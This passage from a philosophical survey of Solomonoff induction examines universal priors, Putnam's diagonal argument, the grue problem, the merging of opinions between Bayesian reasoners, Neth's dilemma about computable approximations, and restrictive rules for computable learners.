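1. Calculate ever better lower estimates of the forecast of a 1 after 1, after 11, after 111, and so on, working on all of them in turn.
2. Eventually one of these estimates exceeds one half, because M learns the computable sequence of endless 1s. Write down that run of 1s and put a 0 after it.
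3. Do the same for runs of 1s added to the string so far. One of them must again produce an estimate above one half, because the string followed by endless 1s is also computable.
4. Continue in this way for ever.

The sequence is computable, so M must learn it. But infinitely often, M gives 1 a probability above one half when the next bit is 0. This contradiction means the forecasts can't be semi-computable.

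This argument is very close to Putnam's original proof, which also added 1s until the method gave another 1 a probability above one half. It requires only lower estimates of the forecast, because once one of these passes one half, the true forecast must be above one half too. M escapes the argument only because its forecasts are limit-computable, so an estimate can pass one half and later fall back, and the program cannot determine when to write the 0.

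A natural repair is to remove the missing probability. Solomonoff's *normalisation* rescales the forecasts at each step so that they add up to 1:

M_norm(xa) = M_norm(x) × M(xa) / (M(x0) + M(x1)), where a is 0 or 1.

In the toy example, normalising raises the forecast of a 1 after 11 from 33/42 to 33/34, or 0.97. The normalised prior is never smaller than M, so it still dominates every computable prior. But it is no longer semi-computable. It is now a true probability distribution, so if it were semi-computable it would be fully computable, and no computable prior dominates all the others. The forecasts remain limit-computable, but the prior itself becomes harder to approximate.

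Another repair is to discard every program that stops writing. This is worse, since we would first have to know which programs those are. Leike and Hutter's results compare the three versions:

| Version of the prior | Probability of a string | Forecast of the next bit |
|---|---|---|
| M | semi-computable | limit-computable |
| M, normalised | limit-computable | limit-computable |
| M without the programs that stop writing | not even limit-computable, on some universal machines | not even limit-computable, on some universal machines |

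### Moving up a level

The diagonal argument also shows that no limit-computable predictor is universal among the limit-computable predictors. We therefore can't find a universal method by accepting all of them as methods, as we might want to do if the best available forecasts are limit-computable. A machine with an oracle for the halting problem can calculate any limit-computable forecast to any requested precision. With this oracle, Putnam's construction produces, for any such predictor, a limit-computable sequence that the predictor never learns.

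We could then widen the collection again, to the semi-measures that a machine with the oracle can approximate from below. This collection has a dominating member, but the machine can't calculate that member's forecasts, even with the oracle. A stronger oracle would make them calculable, but it would also create a larger collection with the same problem. According to *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026), the gap between the prior and its forecasts reappears for every deterministic oracle.

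A *reflective oracle*, which sometimes answers at random, can avoid the problem. It answers questions about the output of machines that can themselves consult the oracle. Such a machine could query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting a 1 is above one half, and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. Any definite answer would be false. But the oracle can answer yes half the time and no half the time, so the machine outputs a 1 with probability exactly one half, and the oracle's rules allow random answers in that case.

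Kusum describes a class of priors defined by machines with a reflective oracle. The class contains a prior that dominates all the others, and a machine with the oracle can compute its forecasts. The best predictor in the class is therefore also usable, which escapes the regress. This doesn't help a reasoner who has only an ordinary computer, because no reflective oracle is computable. If one were, an ordinary program could compute the forecasts, and Putnam's argument would apply to them.

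### When should the calculation stop?

A reasoner who approximates M must forecast each bit before it arrives, so she has to decide when to stop calculating. Sterkenburg argues that this decision brings back the original conflict.

Suppose a forecaster calculates for n minutes before her nth forecast. That rule is computable, so the resulting predictor is also computable and has a computable diagonal sequence that it never learns. More cautious rules have the same problem. She might wait until her estimate has moved by less than 0.01 over the last million steps. Because the estimates converge, she will always stop, so this procedure is also a computable predictor with its own diagonal sequence.

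Ideally, she would stop once the estimate really is within 0.01 of M's forecast. This would preserve universality if she tightened the margin over time, but no algorithm can determine when to stop, since that would make the forecasts computable. She therefore loses universality with any stopping rule she can follow.

Randomising doesn't help either, although it helped the ignorant expert pass a forecasting test. If a randomised procedure is certain to finish, a program can calculate its average forecast as precisely as required. A diagonal sequence built against that average is therefore computable, and the procedure isn't guaranteed to learn it.

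One can instead treat M as an ideal that no one need be able to use. Sterkenburg asks why such an ideal should involve semi-measures. The mixture of all computable priors learns the same patterns, is a proper probability distribution, and rests on a simpler assumption, that the source is computable. A defender can answer that M is at least easier to approximate. Hutter and Muchnik constructed one version of the mixture over computable priors and report that it is not even limit-computable. But if the aim was to satisfy both of Putnam's conditions, M comes closer to the second without meeting it. Sterkenburg's conclusion that no universal method of prediction exists seems hard to avoid.

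### Green emeralds and grue emeralds

There are infinitely many universal machines, and each has its own universal prior. Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction shows why the choice of machine matters. An emerald is *grue* if it is green and among the first thousand that anyone examines, or blue and examined later. If the first thousand are all green, they fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first hypothesis implies that the next emerald will be green and the second that it will be blue.

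Observations of emeralds can be coded as 1 for green and 0 for blue. For any universal machine U, we can define a machine V that runs U's programs but flips every output bit after the thousandth. V is also universal, because it can print any given sequence by running a program that prints the flipped version on U. After a thousand 1s, V's prior gives a 0 the same probability that U's prior gives another 1. So if a reasoner using U's prior is 99.9 per cent confident that the next emerald will be green, a reasoner using V's prior is equally confident that it will be blue.

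V's arbitrary switch is no reason to prefer U, because we can equally describe U as a machine that runs V's programs and flips every bit after the thousandth. Each machine looks contrived when described in terms of the other, as Goodman found with his predicates. If the next emerald is green, the second reasoner will abandon grue, but we could define another machine with the switch at the two-thousandth emerald.

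Defenders often appeal to the *invariance theorem*. Any two universal machines can simulate each other, so the shortest programs for a sequence on the two machines differ in length by at most a constant. Sterkenburg points out that whether this difference is negligible depends on whether we fix the machines or the sequence first. For two fixed machines, the constant becomes negligible per bit as the sequence grows. But a reasoner has a particular body of data, and for a fixed sequence we can choose machines that make the difference as large as we like.

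*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) accepts that universal priors can distribute probability arbitrarily over the sequences of any fixed length. It illustrates the problem with arithmetic modulo 19, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 18. An unknown function is known to take 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The function x fits these values, and so does x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), but the first takes 0 to 0 and the second takes 0 to 9. Belonging to a small family of functions doesn't favour x, because the second function belongs to an equally small one.

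Their solution is to let the reasoner's existing information determine the machine. A hypothesis then deserves a high weight if a short program can specify it given everything the reasoner already has, such as stored data and known methods. They prove that another predictor can outdo this relativised prior only to the extent that the predictor's code already contains information about the data. For example, a predictor with next year's results written into its program will do better, but nobody could have known to choose it.

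This gives a principled way to choose a machine for a particular reasoner. But simplicity alone no longer settles the choice, since reasoners with different information will start from different priors. It is also unclear how much the proposal helps with Goodman's problem. Someone brought up to classify stones as grue and bleen (the opposite pattern) would have short programs for those concepts, so under the proposal she should expect blue.

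### How far do universal priors merge?

Another common reply is that the choice of machine makes no difference in the long run. If the data come from a computable source, the forecasts of both priors converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, and therefore to each other. So the reasoners who used U and V will come to agree on any computable sequence of emeralds.

This result holds only in the limit, and the V reasoner's mistake about the next emerald can come as late as we like if we choose V accordingly. It also requires a computable source. Sterkenburg reports that for any two universal priors there are sequences on which their forecasts do not converge to each other. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem makes reasoners certain that they will come to agree, whatever the source, if their priors are probability distributions that dominate each other. Universal priors dominate each other,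 but Sterkenburg notes that the theorem is harder to interpret when the priors are semi-measures, as these are.

The sequences on which convergence fails can look typical of their source. A sequence is *Martin-Löf random* for a source if it passes every computable test of whether it could have come from that source, including the law of large numbers. Almost every sequence that a fair coin produces is random in this sense. Convergence with probability 1 allows failure on a set of sequences with probability zero, and for a long time nobody knew whether that set could contain random sequences. Hutter and Muchnik showed that it can, at least for some universal priors.

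Their proof starts with a universal prior M and builds a sequence α that is random for a fair coin. At the nth step, the next bit is 0 if M gives the resulting string a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, and 1 otherwise. This keeps M's probability for the first n bits at or below the fair coin's, which ensures that α is random. They then construct a semi-computable semi-measure ν that is certain of the next bit whenever α is about to continue with 01. Finally, they form the mixture

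M′ = (8/9)ν + (1/9)M.

M′ is a universal prior, because it assigns every finite string at least a ninth of the probability that M assigns it. But whenever α continues with 01, M′ gives the 0 a probability of at least 2/3, when the correct value is 1/2. A random sequence contains 01 at a steady rate, so the forecasts never converge to 1/2.

Hutter and Muchnik left open whether every universal prior fails on some random sequence. They found a semi-computable semi-measure whose forecasts converge on every random sequence of every computable source, but it isn't universal because it doesn't dominate all other semi-computable semi-measures. A coin will produce α with probability zero, so nobody should expect to see this failure in practice. It still matters to the argument about machines, because a defender can't say that universal priors agree on all typical data if "typical" means random. The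 guarantee holds only with probability 1 under a computable source, and it covers only the universal priors themselves, not the computable approximations that someone would actually use.

### What is the missing probability?

After the data 11, the toy machine's forecasts add up to 0.81. A reasoner who takes M to express her beliefs must account for the other 0.19. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe the options for doing so in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

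The literal reading of the missing probability is that the data may end. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for every semi-measure that gives the empty string probability 1, exactly one probability distribution over finite and infinite sequences fits this reading. The missing probability at x is the probability that the sequence stops at x. Some researchers who study agents that act as well as predict have interpreted this as the agent's chance of death.

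Alternatively, the gap may be a defect. On this view, M should redistribute the probability of the mixture's members that have stopped making predictions to those that still predict. Normalisation does this and raises the forecast of a 1 to 0.97, but Wyeth and Hutter see no uniquely correct way to redistribute the probability.

They suggest treating the gap as ignorance. The semi-measure then stands for a set of probability distributions, each assigning the missing 0.19 differently. The probability of a 1 lies between 0.79 and 0.98, and the reasoner has no opinion about where.

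How we interpret the missing probability can change which action is best. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment with two actions. The safe one gives a reward of 1 in each round. The risky one gives a reward of 2 with probability 1/2, and the other half of the probability is missing. Rewards in successive rounds are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so always playing safe is worth 1. If the missing probability means that everything stops before the reward arrives, always taking the risk is worth only 2/3. If it means ignorance, and the reasoner assumes the worst possible rewards from then on, taking the risk is worth 4/3, because every reward is at least 1. The risky action is therefore better under this supposedly pessimistic rule, even though it is worse when the missing probability is read as death.

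Assuming the worst has a technical advantage, because in some cases an algorithm can approximate the resulting values from below but could not do so under the death reading. But Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism, and they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death.

Sterkenburg doubts that any such interpretation is needed. Semi-measures entered the theory because they make a dominating semi-computable element possible, and he regards them mainly as a formal necessity. He also thinks the literal reading conflicts with the claim that binary prediction is a universal model of learning, since the bits could encode the possible end of the world like any other event.

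A result by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane gives a further reason to distrust the literal reading. Suppose that every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits need not follow any computable rule. As Kusum reports, M can fail to learn this regularity, although its normalised version always does. Since the normalised forecasts of the even bits converge to certainty, M must be giving little probability to the wrong bit. The missing probability is therefore what keeps M's own forecasts from converging. On the literal reading, M repeatedly assigns a substantial probability to the data being about to end, however long they continue.

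## Can computable approximations inherit the ideal's convergence?

Defenders of universal priors have two standard replies to criticism. When critics object that the prior depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine, defenders answer that any two universal priors will merge as the data accumulate. When critics object that nobody can calculate a universal prior, defenders answer that people can use a *computable approximation*, a computable prior that stands in for the uncomputable one. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that nobody can rely on both replies, because the priors that merge are uncomputable and so people cannot use them.

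### The dilemma, premise by premise

The argument has five premises:

1. Different universal machines yield different universal priors, and the choice between them looks arbitrary. The defence is that these priors merge.
2. No universal prior is computable. The defence is that a reasoner can use a computable approximation.
3. Every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence, as Putnam's diagonal argument shows.
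4. Two computable approximations may differ over which sequences get probability zero.
5. If one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, the two are not guaranteed to merge.

A reasoner therefore can't cite merging to show that her choice of machine is harmless and also cite approximations to show that her method is usable, because relying on merging means keeping the uncomputable prior.

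A simple example supports the fourth premise. One computable prior might treat the data as tosses of a coin that lands 1 with probability 0.3, and another might put the probability at 0.7. Each assigns probability 1 to a long-run frequency to which the other assigns probability 0. Putnam's theorem shows that no computable prior dominates every computable prior. This rules out the obvious remedy, which would be to accept only such dominant priors as approximations. They would merge because they would dominate one another.

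Neth treats the method of approximation as a black box. One simple method is to stop searching for programs after a fixed time and weight the ones found so far. He requires only that the result be a computable probability distribution. It has to be computable because an approximation is meant to be used. It has to be a probability distribution for two standard Bayesian reasons. A reasoner whose probabilities break the axioms will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, and some set of probabilities that obeys the axioms is more accurate than hers whatever happens.

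Disputing the second requirement does not help a defender. The forecasts of a semi-measure add up to at most 1, so at least one of the two possible next bits gets a probability of one half or less. If the semi-measure is computable, a program can keep choosing such a bit, with the usual allowance for rounding, and the diagonal argument still works. Neth also normalises the universal priors themselves, which lets the Blackwell–Dubins theorem apply to them directly and gives his opponents the strongest form of the first reply.

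He describes the conflict as a fairly direct consequence of Putnam's argument, and conjectures that nobody had pointed it out because people had discussed the two replies separately. Merging belongs to ideal theory, which ignores limits on computation, while approximation belongs to the attempt to connect ideal theory with practice. Someone who takes the objections one at a time can give a reasonable answer to each without noticing that the answers concern different priors.

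### Two reasoners who may never agree

A small example shows how the disagreement arises. Dora's prior, p, treats every bias of a coin as equally likely, which gives Laplace's rule of succession. Emil's prior, p′, puts half its weight on p and half on the sequence 010101…. Both priors are computable, and both give every finite string positive probability. The table shows what happens if the data alternate.

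| Data so far | Emil's probability for the pattern | Actual next bit | Emil's probability for that bit | Dora's probability for that bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 7/9 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 6/7 | 0 | 13/14 | 1/2 |
| 010 | 12/13 | 1 | 62/65 | 2/5 |
| 0101 | 30/31 | 0 | 61/62 | 1/2 |
| 0101010101 | 2772/2773 | 0 | 5545/5546 | 1/2 |

In the fifth row, Laplace's rule gives the string 0101 a probability of 1/30, and the pattern gives it 1. Emil started with equal weights, so he now favours the pattern by 30 to 1. The pattern implies that the next bit is 0, and Laplace's rule gives 0 a probability of one half, so Emil's forecast is 30/31 + (1/31 × 1/2) = 61/62.

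Their forecasts never come together on this sequence. Dora's probability for the actual next bit never exceeds one half, while Emil's approaches 1. The total variation distance between them, which is the largest gap between their probabilities for any event, also grows. They differ most on the pattern itself. Dora always gives it probability zero, so the distance equals Emil's probability for the pattern. This probability starts at 1/2, reaches 30/31 after four bits and approaches 1.

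Emil does not consider this a remote possibility, since he gave the sequence a probability of 1/2 at the start. Dora, however, gives the pattern a probability of 1/2772 of lasting ten bits and about one in 3.9 million of lasting twenty, and she is certain that it will break at some point. When it does, Emil will drop the pattern and his forecasts will match hers exactly from then on. Dora is therefore certain of merging with Emil, as the Blackwell–Dubins theorem implies. Her prior is absolutely continuous with respect to his, though not the reverse, because p′ gives every event at least half the probability that p does.

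### Merging or maximal disagreement

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem shows only that absolute continuity is sufficient for merging. If absolute continuity were not also necessary, Neth could conclude only that the theorem's guarantee was missing, and a defender could look for another.

Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, close this gap. Two reasoners *polarise* in the limit if the total variational distance between them approaches 1 as they learn the same data. For any priors p and q, we can split p into two parts:

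p = δ·pₐ + (1 − δ)·pₛ.

Here pₐ is absolutely continuous with respect to q, and pₛ assigns probability one to some event to which q assigns probability zero. The number δ, between 0 and 1, measures how far p is absolutely continuous with respect to q. Nielsen and Stewart prove that p assigns probability δ to merging with q and probability 1 − δ to polarising. These probabilities sum to one, so a reasoner can't coherently expect the distance to settle at 0.6, say, or to swing back and forth for ever.

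To see why, suppose that q gives some event probability zero and p gives it positive probability. Conditionalising on a finite string can't raise q's probability for the event above zero. But a standard theorem implies that a reasoner with prior p is certain that, if the event is true, her own probability for it will approach 1. She therefore expects the gap between her probability and q's to approach 1, the maximum, if the event is true.

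The theorem requires the two reasoners to be able to learn from the same data, so q must give positive probability to every finite string that p considers possible. q may rule out an event that p considers possible only if no finite amount of data can settle whether it occurs, such as the bits alternating for ever. Nielsen and Stewart stress that this is a mild relaxation of absolute continuity. Even so, the reasoners are no longer certain to converge to agreement, and may converge to maximal disagreement instead.

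It also follows that a reasoner is certain of merging only if δ = 1, that is, only if her prior is absolutely continuous with respect to the other one. Nielsen and Stewart credit Kalai and Lehrer with the first proof of this converse, in 1994. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) also shows that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging, so Neth's fifth premise is secure.

Emil's prior already has the form of the split, with δ = 1/2. He gives probability 1/2 to merging with Dora and 1/2 to polarising. To make the failure mutual, we can add Faye, whose prior p″ puts half its weight on Laplace's rule and half on 10010101…, the diagonal sequence of Emil's prior. Emil therefore gives this sequence probability zero. Faye gives probability zero to 010101…. The table shows the probability that each reasoner gives to merging with each of the others.

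| | with Dora | with Emil | with Faye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora's probability of merging | – | 1 | 1 |
| Emil's probability of merging | 1/2 | – | 1/2 |
| Faye's probability of merging | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |

Emil and Faye have each added a pattern that Laplace's rule can't learn, as a critic of the rule would recommend. Each now thinks they are as likely as not to end in maximal disagreement.

The size of δ does not determine how large the disagreement will be if it occurs. If Emil had given the alternating pattern a weight of only one in a million, he would be almost certain of merging with Dora. But after thirty alternating bits, his probability for the pattern would be above 0.999, and hers would still be zero. Two reasoners can also start far apart and be certain to merge, because absolute continuity depends on whether one reasoner rules out something that the other does not. Nielsen and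 Stewart point out that probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 for an event don't violate absolute continuity, although probabilities of 0.000001 and 0 do.

Disagreement can grow for a while without any such difference. In an example that Nielsen and Stewart borrow from work on imprecise probabilities, one person gives a proposition probability 0.1 and another gives it 0.9. They agree that a coin is fair and independent of the proposition. Both therefore give probability 1/2 to a "match", in which the coin lands heads and the proposition is true, or tails and the proposition is false. If they see the coin land heads, their probabilities for a match move to 0.1 and 0.9, although neither has made a mistake. They would agree again if they learned whether the proposition is true, but no finite amount of data would bring Dora and Emil into agreement while the bits keep alternating.

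### Agreement by way of the ideal

The mixture of all computable priors dominates each computable prior, so anyone with a computable prior is certain of merging with an ideal reasoner who uses the mixture. Dora and Emil are both certain of this, but it doesn't follow that Emil is certain of merging with Dora, because each person's certainty covers only the sequences that their own prior doesn't rule out. If the bits alternate for ever, the ideal reasoner will come to agree with Emil. Dora's certainty of merging with the ideal reasoner doesn't cover this case, because she gave that sequence probability zero.

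In the other direction, even the certainty disappears. For any computable prior q, the mixture gives positive probability to q's diagonal sequence, which q gives probability zero. By Nielsen and Stewart's theorem, the ideal reasoner must therefore give some positive probability to ending in maximal disagreement with q. So the dilemma arises even between a single approximation and the ideal it is supposed to approximate, not just between two approximations.

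A defender can fairly reply that this probability can be made very small. If the weights in the mixture add up to 1, some finite set of computable priors accounts for at least 99.9 per cent of the total, and we can include the fair-coin prior in that set. A mixture of finitely many computable priors is computable. The ideal reasoner gives a probability of at least 0.999 to merging with this finite mixture, because at least that share of her prior is absolutely continuous with respect to it.

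This helps less than it seems to, because no program can produce a suitable approximation for every tolerance we might request. If one could, we could combine its outputs for tolerances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on into a single computable mixture. The ideal reasoner would be certain of merging with that mixture, so the mixture would have to give every computable sequence positive probability, which Putnam's theorem rules out. The 99.9 per cent figure, which was meant to reassure us about the choice of machine, also depends on that choice, because the machine determines the weights. An approximation that covers nearly everything by one machine's weights may cover very little by another's.

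In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg accepts the observation behind Neth's dilemma and states it without reference to either reasoner's expectations. Even if a computable source generates the data, two approximations need not converge to the same forecasts with probability 1 under that source. In the example, the source that always produces 010101… is computable, but Dora and Emil never agree in their forecasts of its data. Any two universal priors would come to agree on this sequence because both learn every computable sequence, whereas the approximations can fail to learn even a pattern this simple.

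If two forecasters both converge to the true probabilities, they converge to each other. So when two approximations disagree forever on data from a computable source, at least one of them has failed to learn the source. Lasting disagreement is therefore a sign of the loss of universality that Putnam's argument had already established. Neth makes the same point about defenders who praise the universal prior for finding any computable pattern, since the approximations no longer do that. His dilemma goes further because it also applies to a defender who claims only that the choice of machine doesn't matter in the end.

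### Two sources of disagreement

Dora's and Emil's priors count as approximations of a universal prior, though they may not look like it, because the notion of approximation is so permissive. Sterkenburg shows that for any computable predictor, we can choose a universal machine and limits on how long its programs may run so that the predictor counts as an approximation of that machine's prior.

Neth distinguishes two ways that approximations can differ. Two reasoners can use the same method of approximation but start from different machines, such as a "natural" machine, which favours green, and a "gruesome" one, which favours grue. They can also start from the same machine but use different methods. Neth calls this second case approximation dependence, and it has no counterpart among the universal priors.

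We can construct a case of the second kind. Suppose Greta and Hans both approximate the prior of the same machine. Before her nth forecast, Greta runs every program of up to n bits for n² steps, weights the programs that fit the data so far, and rescales the forecasts so that they add up to 1. Her method is computable, so it has a computable diagonal sequence. Some program on their shared machine prints that sequence, but it runs too slowly for Greta to use, because it has to reproduce all her calculations and then contradict her forecasts. Hans follows the same procedure with a time limit long enough for that program to keep up. He gives its output a fixed share of the weight, so his forecasts of the sequence converge to the correct bits, while Greta's do not, even though they chose the same machine and the same measure of simplicity.

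More data would remove the effect of the machine if the reasoners could use the universal priors themselves. More calculation would remove the effect of the method if the data stopped growing, because Greta's and Hans's estimates for any one string would converge to the same value if they both kept calculating for ever. A reasoner who has to forecast each bit before it arrives cannot fully use either remedy, because any computable schedule for her calculations misses some patterns.

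This limits what a defender can gain by rejecting the first premise. Some have looked for a natural universal machine, and Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland propose to let a reasoner's existing information determine the machine. If such a proposal succeeded, the choice of machine would no longer be arbitrary, and nobody would need merging to excuse it. Neth replies that the choice of method would remain. He sets aside a further choice about how to code something like the state of the stock market as a string of bits.

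### Can a physical reasoner hold an uncomputable prior?

An anonymous referee suggested to Neth that someone could avoid this problem by adopting a universal prior as her own and using computable approximations only to estimate and report her probabilities. The approximations may fail to merge, but her opinions are given by the universal prior itself, so they merge with those of anyone else who has adopted a universal prior.

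Neth grants that this would avoid the problem if anyone could do it. He doubts that anyone can, because it seems plausible that any physical reasoner can represent and act on only a computable prior. He also admits that the answer depends on what makes it true that a reasoner has one prior and not another, a difficult question he doesn't try to settle.

One common answer is that a person's probabilities depend only on the bets she is disposed to make. On this view, Neth is right about any machine whose program always reaches a definite answer. The program determines what the machine would bet after every possible string of data, so the prior implied by its bets is computable. The same holds for a human if an algorithm could reproduce her behaviour. Someone who thinks the brain does something no algorithm can do could reject this conclusion, but she would then need a reason to think that the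 brain follows a universal prior.

The referee's proposal does better if we judge the reasoner by her commitments. The definition of a universal prior is short, and a person can understand it and sincerely accept it as her standard of correctness. She can also write a program whose estimates for any given string would converge to the right forecast if it ran forever. In this sense, she has a finite object that determines all the uncomputable forecasts. We might compare her to someone who believes whatever follows from a set of axioms but has derived only a few of the consequences.

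But even if we accept this account, it doesn't rescue the first reply. Merging was supposed to reassure a critic that two people who start with different machines will eventually draw the same conclusions from the same evidence. If each has a universal prior only in the sense of being committed to it, their priors will merge, but neither person can consult them. Their forecasts and bets come from their approximations, which may never merge. Neth therefore seems too generous in conceding that the proposal would get around the problem.

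### Approximations that are required to merge

Another response is to accept only approximations that are absolutely continuous with respect to one another. One easy way to do this is to require every approximation to be a mixture, with positive weights, over the sequences whose nth bit some program can calculate within 2ⁿ steps. A program can list these sequences, because it can cut off any calculation that runs over the limit and print a 0 instead. If one such mixture gives an event probability zero, then the event contains none of the listed sequences, so every other mixture over the list also gives it probability zero. All the approximations would therefore merge.

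Neth replies that this restriction requires an assumption about the world that goes beyond computability. Every permitted approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and all of them must rule out the same sequences in advance. The universal prior was attractive because it was supposed to avoid such assumptions.

In practice, a scientist may lose little by ignoring patterns outside the list. A method that printed the earlier bits of such a pattern within the limit would need more than 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰, to calculate it as far as the hundredth bit, so nobody could check the pattern against much data. The assumption is also far weaker than Carnap's restriction to laws of finite span. A defender who adopts it has a computable method, a guarantee of merging and a clear statement of what the method takes for granted.

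The universal prior no longer has a special role. The approximations merge because their users have agreed on a list of hypotheses, and any other agreed list would have the same effect. Someone also has to choose the step limit. A group that allowed 4ⁿ steps would give positive probability to some sequences that the first group ruled out, so a member of the second group could not be certain of merging with a member of the first. An arbitrary choice of limit has replaced the arbitrary choice of machine, though people can discuss the limit openly and give practical reasons for it.

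A defender can therefore reject only the first two premises, which describe what she needs the replies for. She can hold that the choice of machine needs no excuse, either because one machine is natural or because every prior expresses someone's assumptions. Or she can hold that the universal prior needs no approximation because it belongs to pure theory. Neither position lets her keep both replies. Neth thinks the second position leaves no clear reason to use an approximation, since none keeps the long-run behaviour that made the ideal attractive. Whether an ideal can still give some guidance in that case is a separate question.

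### What did Bayesians promise?

Neth accepts that his argument raises no new problem for subjective Bayesians, who think rationality leaves the choice of prior largely free. He quotes Leonard Savage, a founder of the subjective view, who wrote that his criteria "do not guarantee agreement on all questions among all honest and freely communicating people". Neth is arguing against anyone who hopes for a prior that is universal or objective because it makes no substantive assumptions.

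Several subjective Bayesians, however, relied on eventual agreement when critics accused them of making science a matter of taste, though they did not promise agreement on every question. Nielsen and Stewart quote a 1963 paper in which Savage himself, with Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman, gave the approximate merging of divergent opinions as one reason people call empirical research objective. Patrick Suppes wrote in 1966 that a well-designed experiment swamps differences in prior opinion. In 2015, Simon Huttegger described diverging opinions as a sign that not enough evidence had yet accumulated. Their defence requires absolute continuity, just as Solomonoff's does.

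If rationality required absolute continuity, Nielsen and Stewart ask, whose prior would everyone else's have to be absolutely continuous with respect to? With uncountably many possibilities, such as all the endless sequences of bits, no single prior can play this role for all the others. If we consider only computable priors, the mixture of all of them can. But every computable prior, including Dora's and Emil's, is already absolutely continuous with respect to that mixture, so the requirement doesn't make their predictions converge.

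A different suggestion is that rational people should avoid giving probability zero to anything possible. Nobody can follow this advice when there are uncountably many possible sequences, because only countably many of them can have positive probability. The advice sounds more reasonable for a countable set, such as the computable sequences, and an ideal reasoner can follow it there, but by Putnam's theorem a computable reasoner can't. She has to give some computable sequences probability zero, and another computable reasoner may not rule out the same ones.

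Neth concludes that computable reasoners can hope for convergence only if they share substantive assumptions about the world. John Earman had suggested in 1992 that such agreement might be part of what makes a group a scientific community, whose members have decided together which hypotheses to take seriously. Nielsen and Stewart object that this is either an empirical claim that needs evidence or a definition that makes the agreement true by stipulation. Even as a definition, it shows the limits of the convergence theorems, which can explain why members of one community come to agree after starting with different degrees of confidence, but not why two communities that have ruled out different patterns should agree, however much data they share.

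## Do rules that are harmless for ideal learners handicap computable ones?

Putnam's argument shows that every computable method has limits, whatever rules it follows. Some rules add a further limit. A rule is *restrictive* for a kind of learner if learners of that kind can solve fewer problems when they obey it. Several rules that sound sensible, such as never proposing a hypothesis that the data already contradict, are restrictive for computable learners but not for ideal ones. If an ideal learner can solve a problem, then one who obeys the rule can solve it too.

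### Two standards of success

A *problem* here is a set of data sequences, any of which might be the true one. To solve it, a single learner must succeed on every sequence in the set.

A learner identifies a sequence if it names a program after each new item of data, using a fixed numbering of all programs, and eventually settles for good on one that generates the sequence. It need not know when it has settled. A learner extrapolates a sequence if it guesses each next bit and makes only finitely many wrong guesses.

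The predictors in Putnam's argument are *total*, meaning that they always give a forecast. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* also allows *partial* learners, programs that may run forever on some data without producing a guess. A partial learner can still learn a sequence as long as it fails to answer only finitely many times.

### Sequences that contain their own program number

*Learning by enumeration* is the crude method of always guessing the first sequence on a list that still fits the data. An ideal learner can solve every problem in this setting that way. A computable learner using this method needs a list that a program can produce, and it can learn only the sequences on that list.

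This excludes some easy problems. Call a sequence *self-describing* if it begins with some number k of 0s, followed by a 1, and program number k generates the whole sequence. For example, if program 5 prints 000001 and then 01 over and over, its output is self-describing. A learner can identify such a sequence by naming a program for endless 0s until the first 1 appears, then counting the 0s and naming the program with that number. A learner can also extrapolate the sequence with only one mistake, on the first 1, by guessing 0 until that 1 appears and then running program k to find each further bit.

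Kleene's *recursion theorem* shows that many of these sequences exist. Suppose a single program, given any number k, can generate a sequence Tₖ. The theorem implies that, for some number e, program e generates Tₑ, so in effect a program can use its own number.

No program can list a set of sequences that includes all the self-describing ones. Given any program that lists sequences, let Tₖ consist of k 0s, a 1, and then bits chosen so that the nth bit after the 1 differs from the nth listed sequence at that position. By the recursion theorem, some Tₑ is self-describing, yet it differs from every sequence on the list. So no computable learner by enumeration can solve this problem, although the counting method solves it easily. Belot traces the example to work by Jānis Bārzdiņš in 1971 and by Lenore and Manuel Blum in 1975.

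For identification, the rule handicaps even total learners, because the counting method names program k without running it. For extrapolation, the handicap appears only if partial learners are allowed. Belot shows that every total extrapolator makes the same guesses as some learner by enumeration. That learner's list takes each possible opening string and continues it with the extrapolator's own guesses. The result does not apply to the extrapolator for self-describing sequences, which is partial. If the data begin with seven 0s and a 1, and program 7 never prints anything, the extrapolator never makes another guess.

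### Conjectures that fit the data

The *consistency* rule requires every conjecture to agree with all the data so far. An ideal learner can always obey it. If it identifies the sequences in some problem, we can replace each conjecture that contradicts the data with the first program in the numbering that fits. The learner's final conjecture is correct, so it fits the data and is never replaced.

A computable learner can't generally make this substitution, because a program it is checking may run forever without producing one of the earlier items. That alone doesn't show that the rule is restrictive, since a cleverer method might find conjectures that fit. Belot credits Rolf Wiehagen with observing in 1976 that there are solvable problems that no computable learner can solve if its conjectures are always consistent.

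A standard example uses sequences of whole numbers. The problem contains every sequence that has a last number above 1 and is generated in full by the program with that number. If a sequence starts 7, 0, 1, 12, 1, 0 and contains only 0s and 1s from then on, program 12 must generate all of it, including the 7. A learner can solve the problem by always naming the most recent number above 1. After the first item it names program 7, which may well print something else or nothing, but the learner's conjecture is right from the 12 onwards.

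Suppose that a consistent computable learner could also solve the problem. Every finite string x begins some sequence in the problem, because the recursion theorem provides a suitable number to put after x, with 0s to follow. The learner's conjecture after any string must therefore fit that string. Its conjecture after x followed by 0 must generate that 0, and its conjecture after x followed by 1 must generate that 1, so these are different programs and at least one of them differs from its conjecture after x alone. A program can therefore start with a number k and repeatedly add a 0 or a 1, whichever makes the learner change its conjecture. By the recursion theorem, there is some k above 1 for which program k generates the resulting sequence. That sequence therefore belongs to the problem, but the learner never settles on a conjecture for it.

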